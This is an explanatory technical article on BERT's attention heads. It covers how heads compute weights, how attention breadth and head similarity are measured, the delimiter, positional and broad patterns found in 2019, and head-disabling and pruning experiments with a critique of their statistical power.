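# Attention-head patterns in BERT: delimiter attention, positional offsets, broad attention, and why heads in one layer look alike

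## How BERT's attention heads work and how their patterns are compared

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. It takes in a passage of text and produces a list of numbers for each word, which other software can use to classify the passage, label its parts or find the answer to a question. Information passes between words only through small components called attention heads, and the standard version of BERT has 144 of them. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) examined which words each head draws on and found that a few patterns recurred and that heads in the same layer often resembled each other. Researchers have suggested that BERT has more heads than it needs, that many of its heads are inactive much of the time, or that heads with similar patterns do different work. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing what a head computes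 and how much of that computation a comparison of two patterns captures.

### The model and its training

BERT is a Transformer, a type of neural network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. The original Transformer had an encoder to read the source sentence and a decoder to write the translation. BERT keeps only the encoder, which is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in one vector (a list of numbers) per token (a word or a piece of a word) and passes an updated vector per token to the next layer.

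BERT's encoder lets each token use context from both its left and its right. OpenAI's GPT, the closest comparable model at the time, let a token use only the context to its left. BERT can therefore have heads that attend to the next token, which is impossible in GPT.

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, reported results mainly for two sizes:

| | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 24 |
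| Heads per layer | 12 | 16 |
| Heads in total | 144 | 384 |
| Length of a token's vector | 768 | 1,024 |
| Length of a head's own vectors | 64 | 64 |
| Parameters | 110 million | 340 million |

Every input begins with a special token, [CLS], and each segment of text ends with another, [SEP]. A pair of sentences looks like this:

> [CLS] the man went to the store [SEP] he bought a gallon of milk [SEP]

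That makes 15 tokens, three of which are not words. For each token, BERT adds three learned vectors, which represent the token's identity, its segment and its position in the sequence. Without the position vector, a head could not single out the previous word, because nothing else in the attention formula depends on order.

Devlin and colleagues first trained BERT on two tasks that need no human labels, a stage called pre-training. In the masked-word task, the training procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random, and the model predicts them from their surroundings. The procedure replaces 80% of the picked tokens with a mask token and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. In the next-sentence task, the model predicts whether the second of two stretches of text followed the first in the source, as it does half the time. The model makes this prediction from the final vector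 of [CLS], but makes no prediction from the final vector of [SEP] in either task.

The training text came from a collection of books (800 million words) and English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words). The sequences were 128 tokens long for the first 90% of training steps and 512 tokens long for the rest.

Users fine-tune BERT for a particular task by adding one output layer and training the whole network a little further on labelled examples. This changes all the parameters, including those of the attention heads. A study of attention patterns may use either the pre-trained model or a fine-tuned one, and the patterns may differ between the two.

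### One head, step by step

A head starts from the token vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ that the layer receives. It multiplies each of them by three learned matrices and adds a learned constant vector each time. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the step out in full:

$$q_i = x_i W^Q + b^Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W^K + b^K, \qquad v_j = x_j W^V + b^V$$

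The three results are the query, the key and the value. The query of token $i$ and the key of token $j$ together settle how much $i$ draws on $j$, and the value of $j$ is what $i$ then receives. To get from the first two to an attention weight, the head takes their dot product, divides it by the square root of their length $d'$, and applies the softmax function, which exponentiates every score and divides by the total:

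$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d'}\right)}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d'}\right)}$$

The division keeps the scores in a workable range. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d'$. With BERT's 64 entries a typical score would be around 8 in size, and dividing by $\sqrt{64} = 8$ brings it back to around 1. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without this step large scores would push the softmax into a region where its gradients are tiny and learning stalls. (Clark and colleagues leave the divisor out of their printed formula, which is a simplification.)

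Last, the head averages the values with these weights and multiplies the result by an output matrix, which turns 64 numbers back into 768:

$$y_i = \Big( \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij} v_j \Big) W^O$$

As a toy example, suppose the input is [CLS] *dogs bark* [SEP]. Queries and keys have four entries each, so the divisor is √4 = 2, and values have two entries each. The query of *bark* is (2, 1, 0, 1).

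| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | (0, 0, 3, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.072 | (1, 0) |
| dogs | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.534 | (4, 2) |
| bark | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.197 | (0, 2) |
| [SEP] | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.197 | (1, 1) |

The exponentials add up to 13.83, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The weighted sum of the values is (2.41, 1.66), most of it from *dogs*. The output matrix then converts this into the vector that the head contributes to *bark*.

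Each of the other three tokens has its own query and therefore its own row of weights. Together, the four rows form the head's attention map for this input, a table whose rows represent the tokens that attend and whose columns represent the tokens they attend to. The map has one dark column if every token attends to [SEP], and a dark diagonal if every token attends to the one before it. For the 15-token example above, BERT-base produces 144 such maps, each with 225 weights.

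Vaswani and colleagues describe the last step slightly differently. In their version, the layer joins its heads' results end to end and multiplies the whole row by one large output matrix. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of online articles on the internals of Transformers, shows that this is the same as multiplying each head's result by its own block of the matrix and adding up the products. The layer then adds that sum to the token's existing vector, rescales the total, and passes it through another network that processes each token separately.

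The outputs of a layer's heads are combined only by addition, so a researcher can remove one head by deleting its term and leaving the rest of the sum intact. Experiments on removing heads work this way. The order of heads within a layer is also arbitrary, because swapping two heads along with their matrices doesn't change the sum. The third head of one layer therefore has no special connection to the third head of the next.

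Heads are usually labeled by layer and then by number within that layer. Both numbers start at 1 in all labels below, so the heads of BERT-base run from 1-1 to 12-12, and Clark and colleagues' head 8-10 is the tenth head of the eighth layer. Some papers count from 0, which makes the same head 7-9.

### Why a head cannot attend to nothing

The softmax divides by the total, so the attention weights from one token always sum to 1. The weights depend only on the differences between scores. If all four scores for *bark* dropped by 100, every exponential would shrink by the same factor, which would cancel in the division and leave the weights unchanged. A token therefore cannot attend to nothing, even if all its scores are low.

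For example, a head might pick out the objects of verbs, while the current token has nothing to do with verbs or objects. If the scores are roughly equal, the head adds an average of the whole passage to the token's vector. If one token scores far above the others, it gets nearly all the weight, and the head's contribution depends on that token's value vector. When that vector is short, the head adds almost nothing.

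The second route needs large scores because an exponential is never zero. If three tokens in a four-token input have equal scores, the fourth must score about 8 higher to reduce their combined weight to a thousandth. With 127 tied tokens instead of three, the gap must be about 11.8. *Quantizable Transformers* (2023), a study of BERT and other models, links this to extreme values elsewhere in the network that make the model hard to store at low numerical precision. Some heads learn to leave a token's vector unchanged or only partly changed, which requires exact zeros among the weights. Training keeps increasing the softmax inputs to bring those weights closer to zero, and this produces the extreme values.

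### Measuring how far attention spreads

Researchers cannot inspect 144 maps for each of a thousand passages by eye, so they reduce them to numbers. For the breadth of a head's attention the standard choice is entropy:

$$H(\alpha_i) = -\sum_{j} \alpha_{ij} \ln \alpha_{ij}$$

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. It is 0 when one token gets all the weight and highest when all tokens get equal weight. For 128 tokens, the maximum is $\ln 128 = 4.85$ nats. In the toy example, the row for *bark* has an entropy of 1.16 nats, and the maximum for four tokens is $\ln 4 = 1.39$. Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy gives a more intuitive figure, the number of tokens that would give the same entropy if they shared the attention equally. For *bark*, this is about 3.2 tokens.

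The maximum entropy rises with the length of the text (it is 6.24 nats for 512 tokens), so entropies from inputs of different lengths are not directly comparable. A head can also have fairly high entropy while giving one token far more weight than any other. If a head gives half its weight to [SEP] and spreads the other half evenly over 127 other tokens, its entropy is 3.12 nats, the same as for even attention over about 22 tokens. Entropy doesn't measure where the attention goes, so a head fixed on the previous word and a head fixed on [SEP] both have entropy close to 0.

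### Measuring how alike two heads are

To compare two heads, researchers feed both the same text and ask, token by token, how different their two rows of weights are. Each row sums to 1 and so has the form of a probability distribution, which means that measures from information theory apply. The one Clark and colleagues used is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It first averages the two distributions $P$ and $Q$ into a midpoint $M = \frac{1}{2}(P + Q)$, and then measures how far each lies from it:

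$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad D(P \,\|\, M) = \sum_j p_j \log \frac{p_j}{m_j}$$

$D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which depends on the order of the two distributions and is infinite whenever the first gives weight to a token to which the second gives none. Comparing $P$ and $Q$ with their midpoint instead of with each other avoids both problems.

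Suppose that for the token *bark* one head puts all its weight on [SEP], and another splits its weight evenly between [SEP] and *dogs*. Averaging the two heads' weights gives 0.75 for [SEP] and 0.25 for *dogs*. The first head's divergence from this average is $\ln(1/0.75) = 0.288$, and the second head's is $0.5 \ln(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 \ln(0.5/0.25) = 0.144$. The mean of the two divergences is 0.216 nats, or 0.311 bits if the logarithms are base 2. In bits, the score is 0 when two heads' weights are identical and 1 when they have no token in common.

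The Jensen-Shannon distance is the square root of the divergence. For the same pair of distributions, the documentation of SciPy, a scientific software library, gives a distance of 0.4645, the square root of 0.216. *Properties of Classical and Quantum Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Briët and Harremoës, 2008) describes the divergence as the square of a metric, which is a measure under which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The divergence itself is not a metric. If a third head puts all its weight on *dogs*, the even-split head is 0.311 bits from each of the other two, so the detour through it is 0.62 bits, while the direct route between the two extremes is 1 bit. With square roots, the detour is 1.12 and the direct route is 1, so the detour is no longer shorter.

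Clark and colleagues call their measure a distance, but their formula sums divergences over all the tokens in their data without taking the square root that would make each one a distance. This choice can change which heads count as close. For example, if one pair of heads differs by 0.25 bits on every token, and another pair agrees perfectly on 60% of tokens and not at all on the other 40%, the first pair is closer by average divergence (0.25 against 0.4), but the second is closer by average distance (0.4 against 0.5).

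Neither version takes account of what kind of token receives the weight. A previous-word head and a next-word head differ by a full bit, the maximum, on nearly every token, though a person would describe both as attending to a neighbour. Shared attention to [SEP] can make different heads look similar. If two heads each give [SEP] 0.6 of their weight and spend the remaining 0.4 on entirely different words, their divergence is only 0.4 bits.

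Attention maps also have limits as evidence of what a model computes. Clark and colleagues regard the meaning of an attention weight as clear because it is how much one token counts in the next vector of another. Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020) report in *A Primer in BERTology*, a survey of more than 150 studies, that others dispute this. They add that the patterns of single heads give an incomplete picture in a network with many layers and non-linear steps between them. By the eighth layer, the vector at the position of *dogs* already holds information from the rest of the sentence, so a large weight on that position doesn't necessarily mean that the head is using the word *dogs*.

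The maps also leave out the value vectors and the output matrix. In the toy example, a second head could have the same queries and keys as the first, and therefore the same attention map and a divergence of 0 between them. If its value vectors had the opposite signs and its output matrix were the same, its output would cancel the first head's output.

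## The patterns first measured in BERT in 2019

Vig looked at individual attention maps and described several recurring patterns in *Deconstructing BERT, Part 2* (2019). In a workshop paper that August, Clark and colleagues measured how common and how strong the patterns are. Later researchers have argued over what the measurements mean but accept that they are correct, and Rogers and colleagues repeat them in their survey.

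Clark and colleagues ran BERT-base on 1,000 random Wikipedia segments, each made up of two consecutive paragraphs and at most 128 tokens long. They formatted the segments as in BERT's pre-training but left every word unmasked. A full-length segment yields 144 attention maps with 16,384 weights each, so the study drew on roughly two billion weights.

The 2019 measurements averaged the weight that each head gave to a particular kind of token. These averages hide how much the weight varies from token to token. A head with an average of 50% on [SEP] may put half of its weight there for every token, or all of its weight there for half of the tokens and none for the rest.

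### Attention to [CLS], [SEP] and punctuation

Delimiter attention in this study means attention to [CLS], [SEP], full stops and commas. Many heads put more than half of their attention on these few tokens. Heads in the early layers attend to [CLS], heads in the middle layers to [SEP], and heads in the last layers to full stops and commas. In layers 6 to 10, [SEP] receives more than half of the attention. It occurs twice in a segment, so it would receive only about 1.6% if attention were spread evenly over 128 tokens.

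Punctuation needs a higher baseline than [SEP] because it is more frequent. In a segment with ten full stops and commas, attention spread evenly across all tokens would give them about 8%, so the same share of attention is less remarkable for punctuation than for [SEP].

Vig traced one [SEP]-focused head, 8-4, back to its queries and keys. The keys of the two [SEP] tokens have a few strongly positive or negative entries, and the rest are close to zero. The queries of ordinary words tend to have matching signs at those entries, so the dot product with a [SEP] key is large whichever word is attending.

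Clark and colleagues tentatively suggest that BERT learned to attend to these tokens because [CLS] and [SEP] are present in every input and are never masked, while full stops and commas are the most common tokens in the data apart from *the*. The uncased version of BERT, which ignores capital letters, shows a similar pattern, so the preference is probably not an accident of one training run. Both versions share the same design and training tasks, however, so the comparison can't rule out that the pattern is specific to BERT. When the attending token is itself a [SEP], more than 90% of its attention goes to the two [SEP] tokens, which Clark and colleagues use as part of their case for treating attention to [SEP] as a no-op.

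### Attention to the previous or next token

Clark and colleagues also measured how much attention each head gives to the current, previous and next tokens. Most heads give little to the current token. Four heads, in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8, give on average more than half of their attention to the previous token. Five heads, two in layer 2 and one each in layers 1, 3 and 6, give more than half to the next token. Attention spread evenly over 128 tokens would give each token less than 1%.

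These nine positional heads make up 6% of the total, although the count depends on the 50% cut-off. Six of them are in the first four layers and none is above the eighth. Rogers and colleagues cite a separate result that fits this pattern, that BERT-base's information about linear word order declines from around layer 4. *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024) identified positional and syntactic heads in BERT-base on several data sets and also found the positional ones mostly in the earlier layers. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) reports that in newer models, which encode position by rotating queries and keys, early heads also tend to respond to position and late heads to content.

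A positional head can be very consistent. *exBERT* (2019), which introduces a tool for searching BERT's heads by example, found that one next-token head pointed to the following word in all 50 retrieved cases. Offsets of more than a few tokens seem to be rare. *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) plotted the queries and keys of every head in BERT for samples of 200 sentences and found no offset larger than two or three tokens.

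### How a head can attend by position

A positional head has to work from the position vectors that BERT adds to its word vectors. Let $w_i$ be the word vector at position $i$ and $p_i$ the position vector. In the first layer, leaving aside the constants and the segment vectors, the dot product of a query and a key is

$$q_i \cdot k_j = (w_i + p_i)\,A\,(w_j + p_j)^{\top}, \qquad A = W^Q (W^K)^{\top}$$

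Multiplying this out gives four terms:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = \underbrace{w_i A w_j^{\top}}_{\text{word-word}} + \underbrace{w_i A p_j^{\top}}_{\text{word-position}} + \underbrace{p_i A w_j^{\top}}_{\text{position-word}} + \underbrace{p_i A p_j^{\top}}_{\text{position-position}}$$

The word-word term can make a verb score highly with its object wherever the two appear. The word-position term could make a particular word attend more to, say, position 40, and the position-word term could make position 40 attend more to a particular word. The position-position term doesn't depend on the words, so it is the same for every text. A head attends to the next token if this term is much larger for $j = i + 1$ than for any other $j$.

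As a simplified example, suppose that each position vector has a 1 in the entry matching its position number and zeros elsewhere, and that the matrix $A$ moves the 1 one place along and multiplies it by a constant. The position-position term then equals that constant for the next token and zero for all others. In a 128-token segment, the next token needs a lead of $\ln 127 = 4.84$ in the final scores to receive half of the weight. If it starts with a lead of 10 and the terms that involve words reduce that lead by 2, it still receives about 96%.

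BERT's query and key vectors have only 64 entries each, too few for each of its 512 positions to have its own. Vig examined head 3-1, which attends to the next token, and found that most entries contributed to the match between a query and the following key. The entries that mattered differed between positions 2, 8 and 14. The [SEP]-focused head relied on the same few entries at every position. These are enough to find a single target, but a next-token head has to find a different target from each position.

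Ke, He and Liu (2020), in *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training*, plotted all four terms for a pre-trained BERT on a batch of sentences. The word-position and position-word terms looked uniform, so the visible structure comes from the word-word and position-position terms. Ke and colleagues attribute the uniformity to how BERT's inputs are built. Each input contains several sentences, and the second part often comes from another document, so a given word can appear almost anywhere and its position number carries little information.

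They also trained a model without the two mixed terms and with separate matrices for words and positions. Its average score on GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tasks, was 84.47, against 82.96 for the ordinary design. The new model also handled the position of [CLS] differently, so we can't attribute the gain to any one change. But dropping the mixed terms evidently didn't hurt performance.

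Wang, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *On Position Embeddings in BERT*, isolated the effect of position by feeding BERT sequences of a single repeated word. The word-word term is then constant and cancels in the softmax, as does the position-word term. The word-position term remains, so the researchers averaged the results over 300 random words to remove the influence of any particular one. In the first layer, averaged over its heads, attention was strongest near the attending token and fell off with distance, in much the same way all along the sequence. A version of BERT they trained further without position vectors spread its attention almost evenly. It also scored far worse at finding answers in a passage (36.5 against 89.4 on a 100-point scale) and somewhat worse on GLUE (76.6 against 82.2).

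The averaged attention in this experiment was nearly symmetrical. This is consistent with individual heads attending only backwards or only forwards, since a previous-token head and a next-token head average out to a symmetrical pattern. A single head can favour one side because its query and key matrices differ, so swapping the two positions changes the position-position term.

Chen, Varoquaux and Suchanek (2023), in *The Locality and Symmetry of Positional Encodings*, used the same repeated-word test and scored how local the attention is by halving each weight for every token of distance. Attention to the current token alone scores 1, attention to a neighbour alone scores 0.5, and attention spread evenly across a 128-token text scores about 0.02 when measured from the middle. They found that position vectors generally produce local, nearly symmetrical attention, and they argue that the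 symmetry has a drawback. When they rearranged a sentence so that an electric guitar was playing a man, a fine-tuned BERT still classified it as implying that a man was playing guitar.

BERT's position vectors are less orderly than the behaviour of its positional heads suggests. In *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?*, Wang and Chen (2020) fitted a linear regression to recover each position's number from its vector. The average error was 34 positions out of 512 for BERT, compared with 1 for GPT-2. Always guessing the middle position would give an average error of 128. In a similar test of which of two positions comes later, the error rate was 19.7% for BERT and 1.6% for GPT-2. BERT's vectors for nearby positions do resemble each other, with a visible break at position 128, the maximum sequence length in the first stage of pre-training.

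Yet some of BERT's heads almost always attend to the next token. The two results are compatible because the regression tests for a single direction along which the vectors advance steadily from the start of the text to the end, and a positional head doesn't need one. Its queries only have to match the following key better than the others, and it can use different vector entries in different parts of the text, as Vig observed. In one next-token head that Yeh and colleagues plotted, the queries and keys formed a spiral, with the start of the sentence on the outside and the end near the centre, so neighbouring tokens stayed close together without lying along a straight line.

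Neighbouring position vectors resemble each other, except at [CLS]. *Position IDs Matter* (2024) found that the vector for its position is no more similar to the vectors next to it than to others. Since [CLS] always comes first, a head could in principle identify it by its word vector or by its position. Position alone can't identify the [SEP] between the two paragraphs, because it moves with the length of the first paragraph.

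The four-term formula is exact only for the first layer, and only ignoring the segment vectors. In later layers, each token's vector mixes information from many words and positions. But each layer adds to the vector it receives, so position information can persist, and the positional heads in layers 6, 7 and 8 presumably depend on it.

### Broad attention

Some heads, especially in the lower layers, attend so broadly that they typically give no word more than 10% of their attention. When that happens, at least ten tokens share the attention, and its entropy is at least $\ln 10 = 2.30$ nats. The maximum for 128 tokens is 4.85 nats. Clark and colleagues found particularly high entropies in the first layer. They describe the output of these broad heads as roughly a bag of vectors, an average over the passage that no single word dominates.

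Vig examined a head of this kind, 1-1, and found that it spread each word's attention fairly evenly over the words in the same sentence and largely ignored the other sentence. Two to four entries of the query and key vectors produced this pattern. These entries tended to have the same sign in the query and the key when both words came from the same sentence, and opposite signs when they did not. In the first layer, information about which sentence a word belongs to can come only from the segment vectors, which the four-term formula omits.

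Entropy is a poor measure of this behaviour. If a 128-token input has two segments of equal length, attention spread evenly over one of them has an entropy of $\ln 64 = 4.16$ nats, not far below the maximum. A head that separates the two segments perfectly would therefore still count as broad.

Broad attention can also depend on position. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) separated the effects of position and content in the first layer of other models that add position vectors to word vectors. Some heads had a positional preference spanning a wide stretch of text, and their outputs were stable summaries of the surrounding words. The paper relates these heads to the broad heads in BERT. A next-token head and a broad head may therefore differ mainly in how sharply the position-position term peaks.

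Clark and colleagues calculated the entropy of attention from [CLS] separately. In most layers it was very close to the entropy for all tokens, but in the last layer it was 3.89 nats, which is the entropy of attention spread evenly over about 49 tokens. They connect this with the next-sentence task, for which the final vector of [CLS] needs information from the whole input. The 3.89 nats is an average over the layer's heads, and individual heads may differ from it. If half of the heads attended evenly to all 128 tokens and the other half to 19, the average would be about the same.

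### A map of the 144 heads

To find out whether heads fall into groups, Clark and colleagues calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence between every pair of heads. Of the 10,296 pairs, 792 consist of heads in the same layer. The study's code, published as *attention analysis*, averages each pair's divergence over the tokens and stores the results in a 144-by-144 table.

The researchers then used multidimensional scaling to place each head on a plane so that the distances between heads match the table as closely as possible. The heads form several clear clusters, many of which correspond to the patterns described above. Heads in the same layer often lie fairly close together. Clark and colleagues found this a little surprising and mention randomly zeroing attention weights during training as a possible cause.

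Only the distances on such a map carry information. *Entropy Analysis of Soccer Dynamics*, which applies the method to football, notes that the axes have no units or special meaning and that the map can be rotated freely. The distances are also approximate, and according to *Networks of Emotion Concepts*, a psychological study that uses the same technique, they will be distorted unless the data have as few dimensions as the map.

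Plotting heads on a plane can distort the distances between them, as BERT's own patterns show. If four idealised heads put all their weight on the previous token, the next token, [CLS] and the final [SEP] respectively, they have four different targets for nearly every token, so every pair of heads is 1 bit apart. But four points on a plane cannot all be equally far from one another. If the method places them at the corners of a square, the heads at opposite corners look 41% further apart than those along a side, even though the actual distances are equal.

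For some sets of heads, more dimensions would not help. Without the square root, the divergence between two heads can be greater than the sum of their divergences from a third head, which is impossible for distances between points.

The usual check on a map is its stress, which measures the total mismatch between the distances on the map and those in the table. Clark and colleagues report no stress value, so readers cannot tell how much the map distorts the distances.

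Biologists have had a similar argument about two-dimensional maps of gene activity in cells. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argue that reducing hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two inevitably distorts the data so much that the maps do more harm than good in exploratory work. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reply that the maps lose the original distances but can still preserve neighbourhoods and classes, which are often what biologists want to see.

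The reply from Lause and colleagues gives some support to the claim that heads in the same BERT layer resemble each other, because that claim is about which heads are close together. But the reply only partly applies, since it defended t-SNE and UMAP, which concentrate on keeping neighbours together, whereas the method behind the BERT map tries to match large distances as well as small ones. A more direct test would skip the map and compare the average divergence of the 792 pairs of heads in the same layer with that of the 9,504 pairs in different layers.

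Even a clear difference in that test would establish only pattern similarity, and shared attention to [SEP] would account for some of it.

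## The view that repeated patterns show BERT has more heads than it needs

Many of BERT's heads produce similar attention maps, which suggests that some heads are unnecessary. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) make this case most directly in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*. They found the same few kinds of map across many heads, and that switching off a head often didn't lower BERT's scores and sometimes raised them. They concluded that even BERT-base is "significantly overparametrized", meaning that it has far more parameters than its tasks require. Two pruning studies from the same year, which removed more heads, support this conclusion.

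### Five types of attention map

Clark and colleagues studied a pre-trained BERT on Wikipedia text. Kovaleva and colleagues mostly examined fine-tuned models, training a separate copy of BERT-base on each of seven GLUE tasks. In MRPC and QQP, the model decides whether two sentences or questions mean the same thing, and in STS-B it rates how similar two sentences are. In RTE and MNLI it judges whether one sentence follows from another, in QNLI whether a sentence answers a question, and in SST-2 whether a remark from a film review is positive.

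Looking through the maps by eye, the researchers sorted them into five types:

| Type | Appearance | Where the attention goes |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical | One or a few dark columns | Mainly [CLS] and [SEP] |
| Diagonal | A dark diagonal line | The previous or next token |
| Vertical + diagonal | Columns and a diagonal | A mix of the two above |
| Block | Dark squares | All tokens of the same sentence, in two-sentence inputs |
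| Heterogeneous | No fixed structure | Varies with the input |

The heterogeneous type takes in everything that does not fit the other four, so the list covers every possible map. (Other researchers count the patterns differently.)

To estimate how common each type is, Kovaleva and colleagues labelled about 400 maps by hand and used them to train an image classifier with eight convolutional layers. It reached an F1 score of 0.86 on the labelled maps, where 1 would be perfect classification. They then ran it on maps from up to 1,000 validation examples per task. The share of maps it classified as heterogeneous ranged from 32% for MRPC to 61% for QQP.

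The researchers call this share an upper bound on the heads that could capture meaningful structure beyond adjacent words and separator tokens. A map with no regular shape may reflect grammar or meaning, or it may reflect nothing of interest. In a summary of the study that the website TOPBOTS republished, they add that at least a third of the heads simply attend to [SEP] and [CLS], which they think can't contribute much meaningful information to the next layer.

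When the researchers searched for heads that link verbs to their subjects or pronouns to nouns, the candidates they found had diagonal maps. Related words are often adjacent in English, so you can't tell from a map alone whether a head follows grammar or position. Some diagonal heads could therefore carry grammatical information that the upper bound doesn't count.

Kovaleva and colleagues checked whether the dark columns in the vertical maps fell on nouns, verbs, pronouns, subjects, objects or negation words. A few heads attended more to some of these after fine-tuning, for example to negation words in QNLI, but the weights were negligible next to those on [CLS] and [SEP]. Fine-tuning changed the last two layers most in every task except QQP, and according to the summary on TOPBOTS, it mainly made the model rely more on vertical patterns. This favours the view that BERT has more heads than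 it needs, because if BERT did well on these tasks by tracking linguistic relations, one would expect fine-tuning to strengthen the heads that track them.

### Disabling one head or one layer

Repetition alone does not establish that BERT can do without a head, so Kovaleva and colleagues also disabled heads and measured the result. They replaced all of a head's attention weights with $1/L$, where $L$ is the number of tokens in the input. In a 20-token input, every token then gives 5% of its attention to each token. The head still passes on an average of the value vectors, but its learned pattern is gone. (Setting a head's output to zero is a different intervention and need not give the same result.)

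In every task, disabling BERT's 144 heads one at a time lowered the score for some heads and raised it for others. The largest gain from disabling a single head ranged from 0.1 percentage points on STS-B to 1.2 on MRPC. On MRPC and RTE, disabling a head picked at random raised the score on average. Disabling all twelve heads of the first layer raised the RTE score by 3.2 points, while disabling a layer lowered the QNLI and MNLI scores by up to 0.2 points.

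Kovaleva and colleagues also asked whether BERT uses the linguistic information that some heads appear to hold. They took 473 short sentences from FrameNet, a database that marks which words play which role in a described situation. In "He was becoming agitated", for instance, *he* is the person who feels the emotion. They left out pairs of adjacent words so that a positional head could not score well by accident. Two heads had average maximum weights of 0.201 and 0.209 on the marked pairs, above the 99th percentile for all heads. Disabling either one did not lower accuracy on any task. They inferred that fine-tuned BERT does not rely on this information.

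Another possibility that fits the surplus view is that the two heads do the same job, so when one is disabled, the other still does it. The summary on TOPBOTS proposes this for BERT in general. Because the researchers disabled only one head at a time, it takes the lack of harm as a sign that many heads have "functional duplicates". If so, the experiment cannot show whether the model uses the information. Rogers and colleagues, whose survey shares three authors with the 2019 study, acknowledge this problem with tests that disable single components.

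Some heads did matter, such as 2-12 and 4-1, which the models for STS-B and RTE both relied on. These heads gave high weights to words that appeared in both input sentences. Comparing two sentences word by word is a reasonable shortcut for both tasks.

Kovaleva and colleagues acknowledge that BERT may not need to be very capable for these tasks. When they fine-tuned a BERT with random starting weights, it still classified 80.5% of SST-2 examples correctly, against 92% for the pre-trained model. A head that makes no difference to SST-2 might still be necessary for a harder task, so the experiments can show only that BERT has more heads than these tasks need.

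### Whether the test sets are large enough

The largest gains were on RTE and MRPC, the two smallest data sets in the study. Their validation sets have 277 and 409 examples (Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues, 2020, *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*), so a gain of 3.2 points on RTE is nine more correct answers, and a gain of 1.2 points on MRPC is five, if that figure refers to accuracy.

Both versions of the model answer the same questions, so the standard check is McNemar's test. It ignores questions that both versions get right or both get wrong. With $b$ answers corrected and $c$ answers spoiled by the change, the statistic is

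$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and it has to exceed 3.84 for significance at the 5% level. On RTE, 15 corrected and 6 spoiled answers would just pass (81/21 = 3.86), while 16 and 7 would fail. On MRPC, five corrected and none spoiled would pass, but six corrected and one spoiled would not. Kovaleva and colleagues report neither these counts nor any significance test.

The reported gains are also the best of many attempts. Suppose that disabling a useless head changes five of the 409 MRPC answers, each as likely to become right as wrong. All five would become right one time in 32, so with 144 heads to try, this should happen four or five times by chance. For RTE, the researchers tried twelve layers. If disabling a layer changed 25 answers at random, the chance of a net gain of at least nine would be about 5% for one layer and nearly 50% for at least one of twelve independent layers.

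*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) estimates how large a difference between two models must be for a GLUE test set to detect it 80% of the time. The estimate is 1.62 points for MRPC, with 1,725 test examples, and 1.23 points for RTE, with 3,000. Scaling by the square root of the sample size gives roughly 3.3 and 4 points for the much smaller validation sets, which is more than the gains in question. This is a rough guide, because disabling one head probably changes fewer answers than switching models, which would make smaller differences detectable. Card and colleagues also warn that significant results from small test sets tend to exaggerate the true effect.

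A second fine-tuned model might also behave differently. Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large 625 times on each of several tasks, changing only the random seeds, and the scores had a standard deviation of 6.9 points on RTE and 6.1 on MRPC, partly because some runs failed to learn. BERT-base seems steadier. Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, report standard deviations of 3 points on RTE and 1 on MRPC over five runs. A gain within one model still stands despite this variation, because the model with a disabled head comes from the same run as its baseline. But it is risky to assume that the first layer harms RTE performance in general, since scores vary between runs and Kovaleva and colleagues report no repeated runs.

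The average gain from disabling a random head is harder to dismiss, because it covers all 144 heads rather than only the best one. But all 144 comparisons use the same baseline and the same small set of questions. If the baseline happened to get a few borderline questions wrong, many small changes to the model would appear to improve it.

So the data are too limited to establish that some heads are harmful. The view that BERT has more heads than it needs rests only on the weaker claim that BERT can lose heads with little loss in performance. Small test sets make this claim hard to check too, because a real loss of one point on RTE is about three answers and would be easy to miss. Stronger evidence has to come from larger test sets and from removing many heads at once.

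### Removing heads from BERT

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, switched off heads in two trained models: BERT-base fine-tuned on MNLI, and a large English-to-French translation Transformer with 16 heads per layer. They set the heads' outputs to zero and did not train the models further afterwards.

Removing one head at a time made little difference in either model. In the translation model's encoder, only 8 of 96 heads produced a statistically significant change in translation quality, and half of those changes were improvements. In BERT, keeping only the best head in one layer and leaving the other layers intact had effects on accuracy ranging from a gain of 0.10 points to a loss of 0.96, none of them significant at the 1% level. The result held when the best head was chosen on separate data.

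A change that fails this test may still be real. The largest losses were 0.72 points in layer 8 and 0.96 in layer 9. Card and colleagues estimate that a paired comparison on the nearly 10,000 examples in MNLI's matched test set can usually detect a difference of 0.67 points, so these two losses may well be real. They are still small for removing eleven of a layer's twelve heads.

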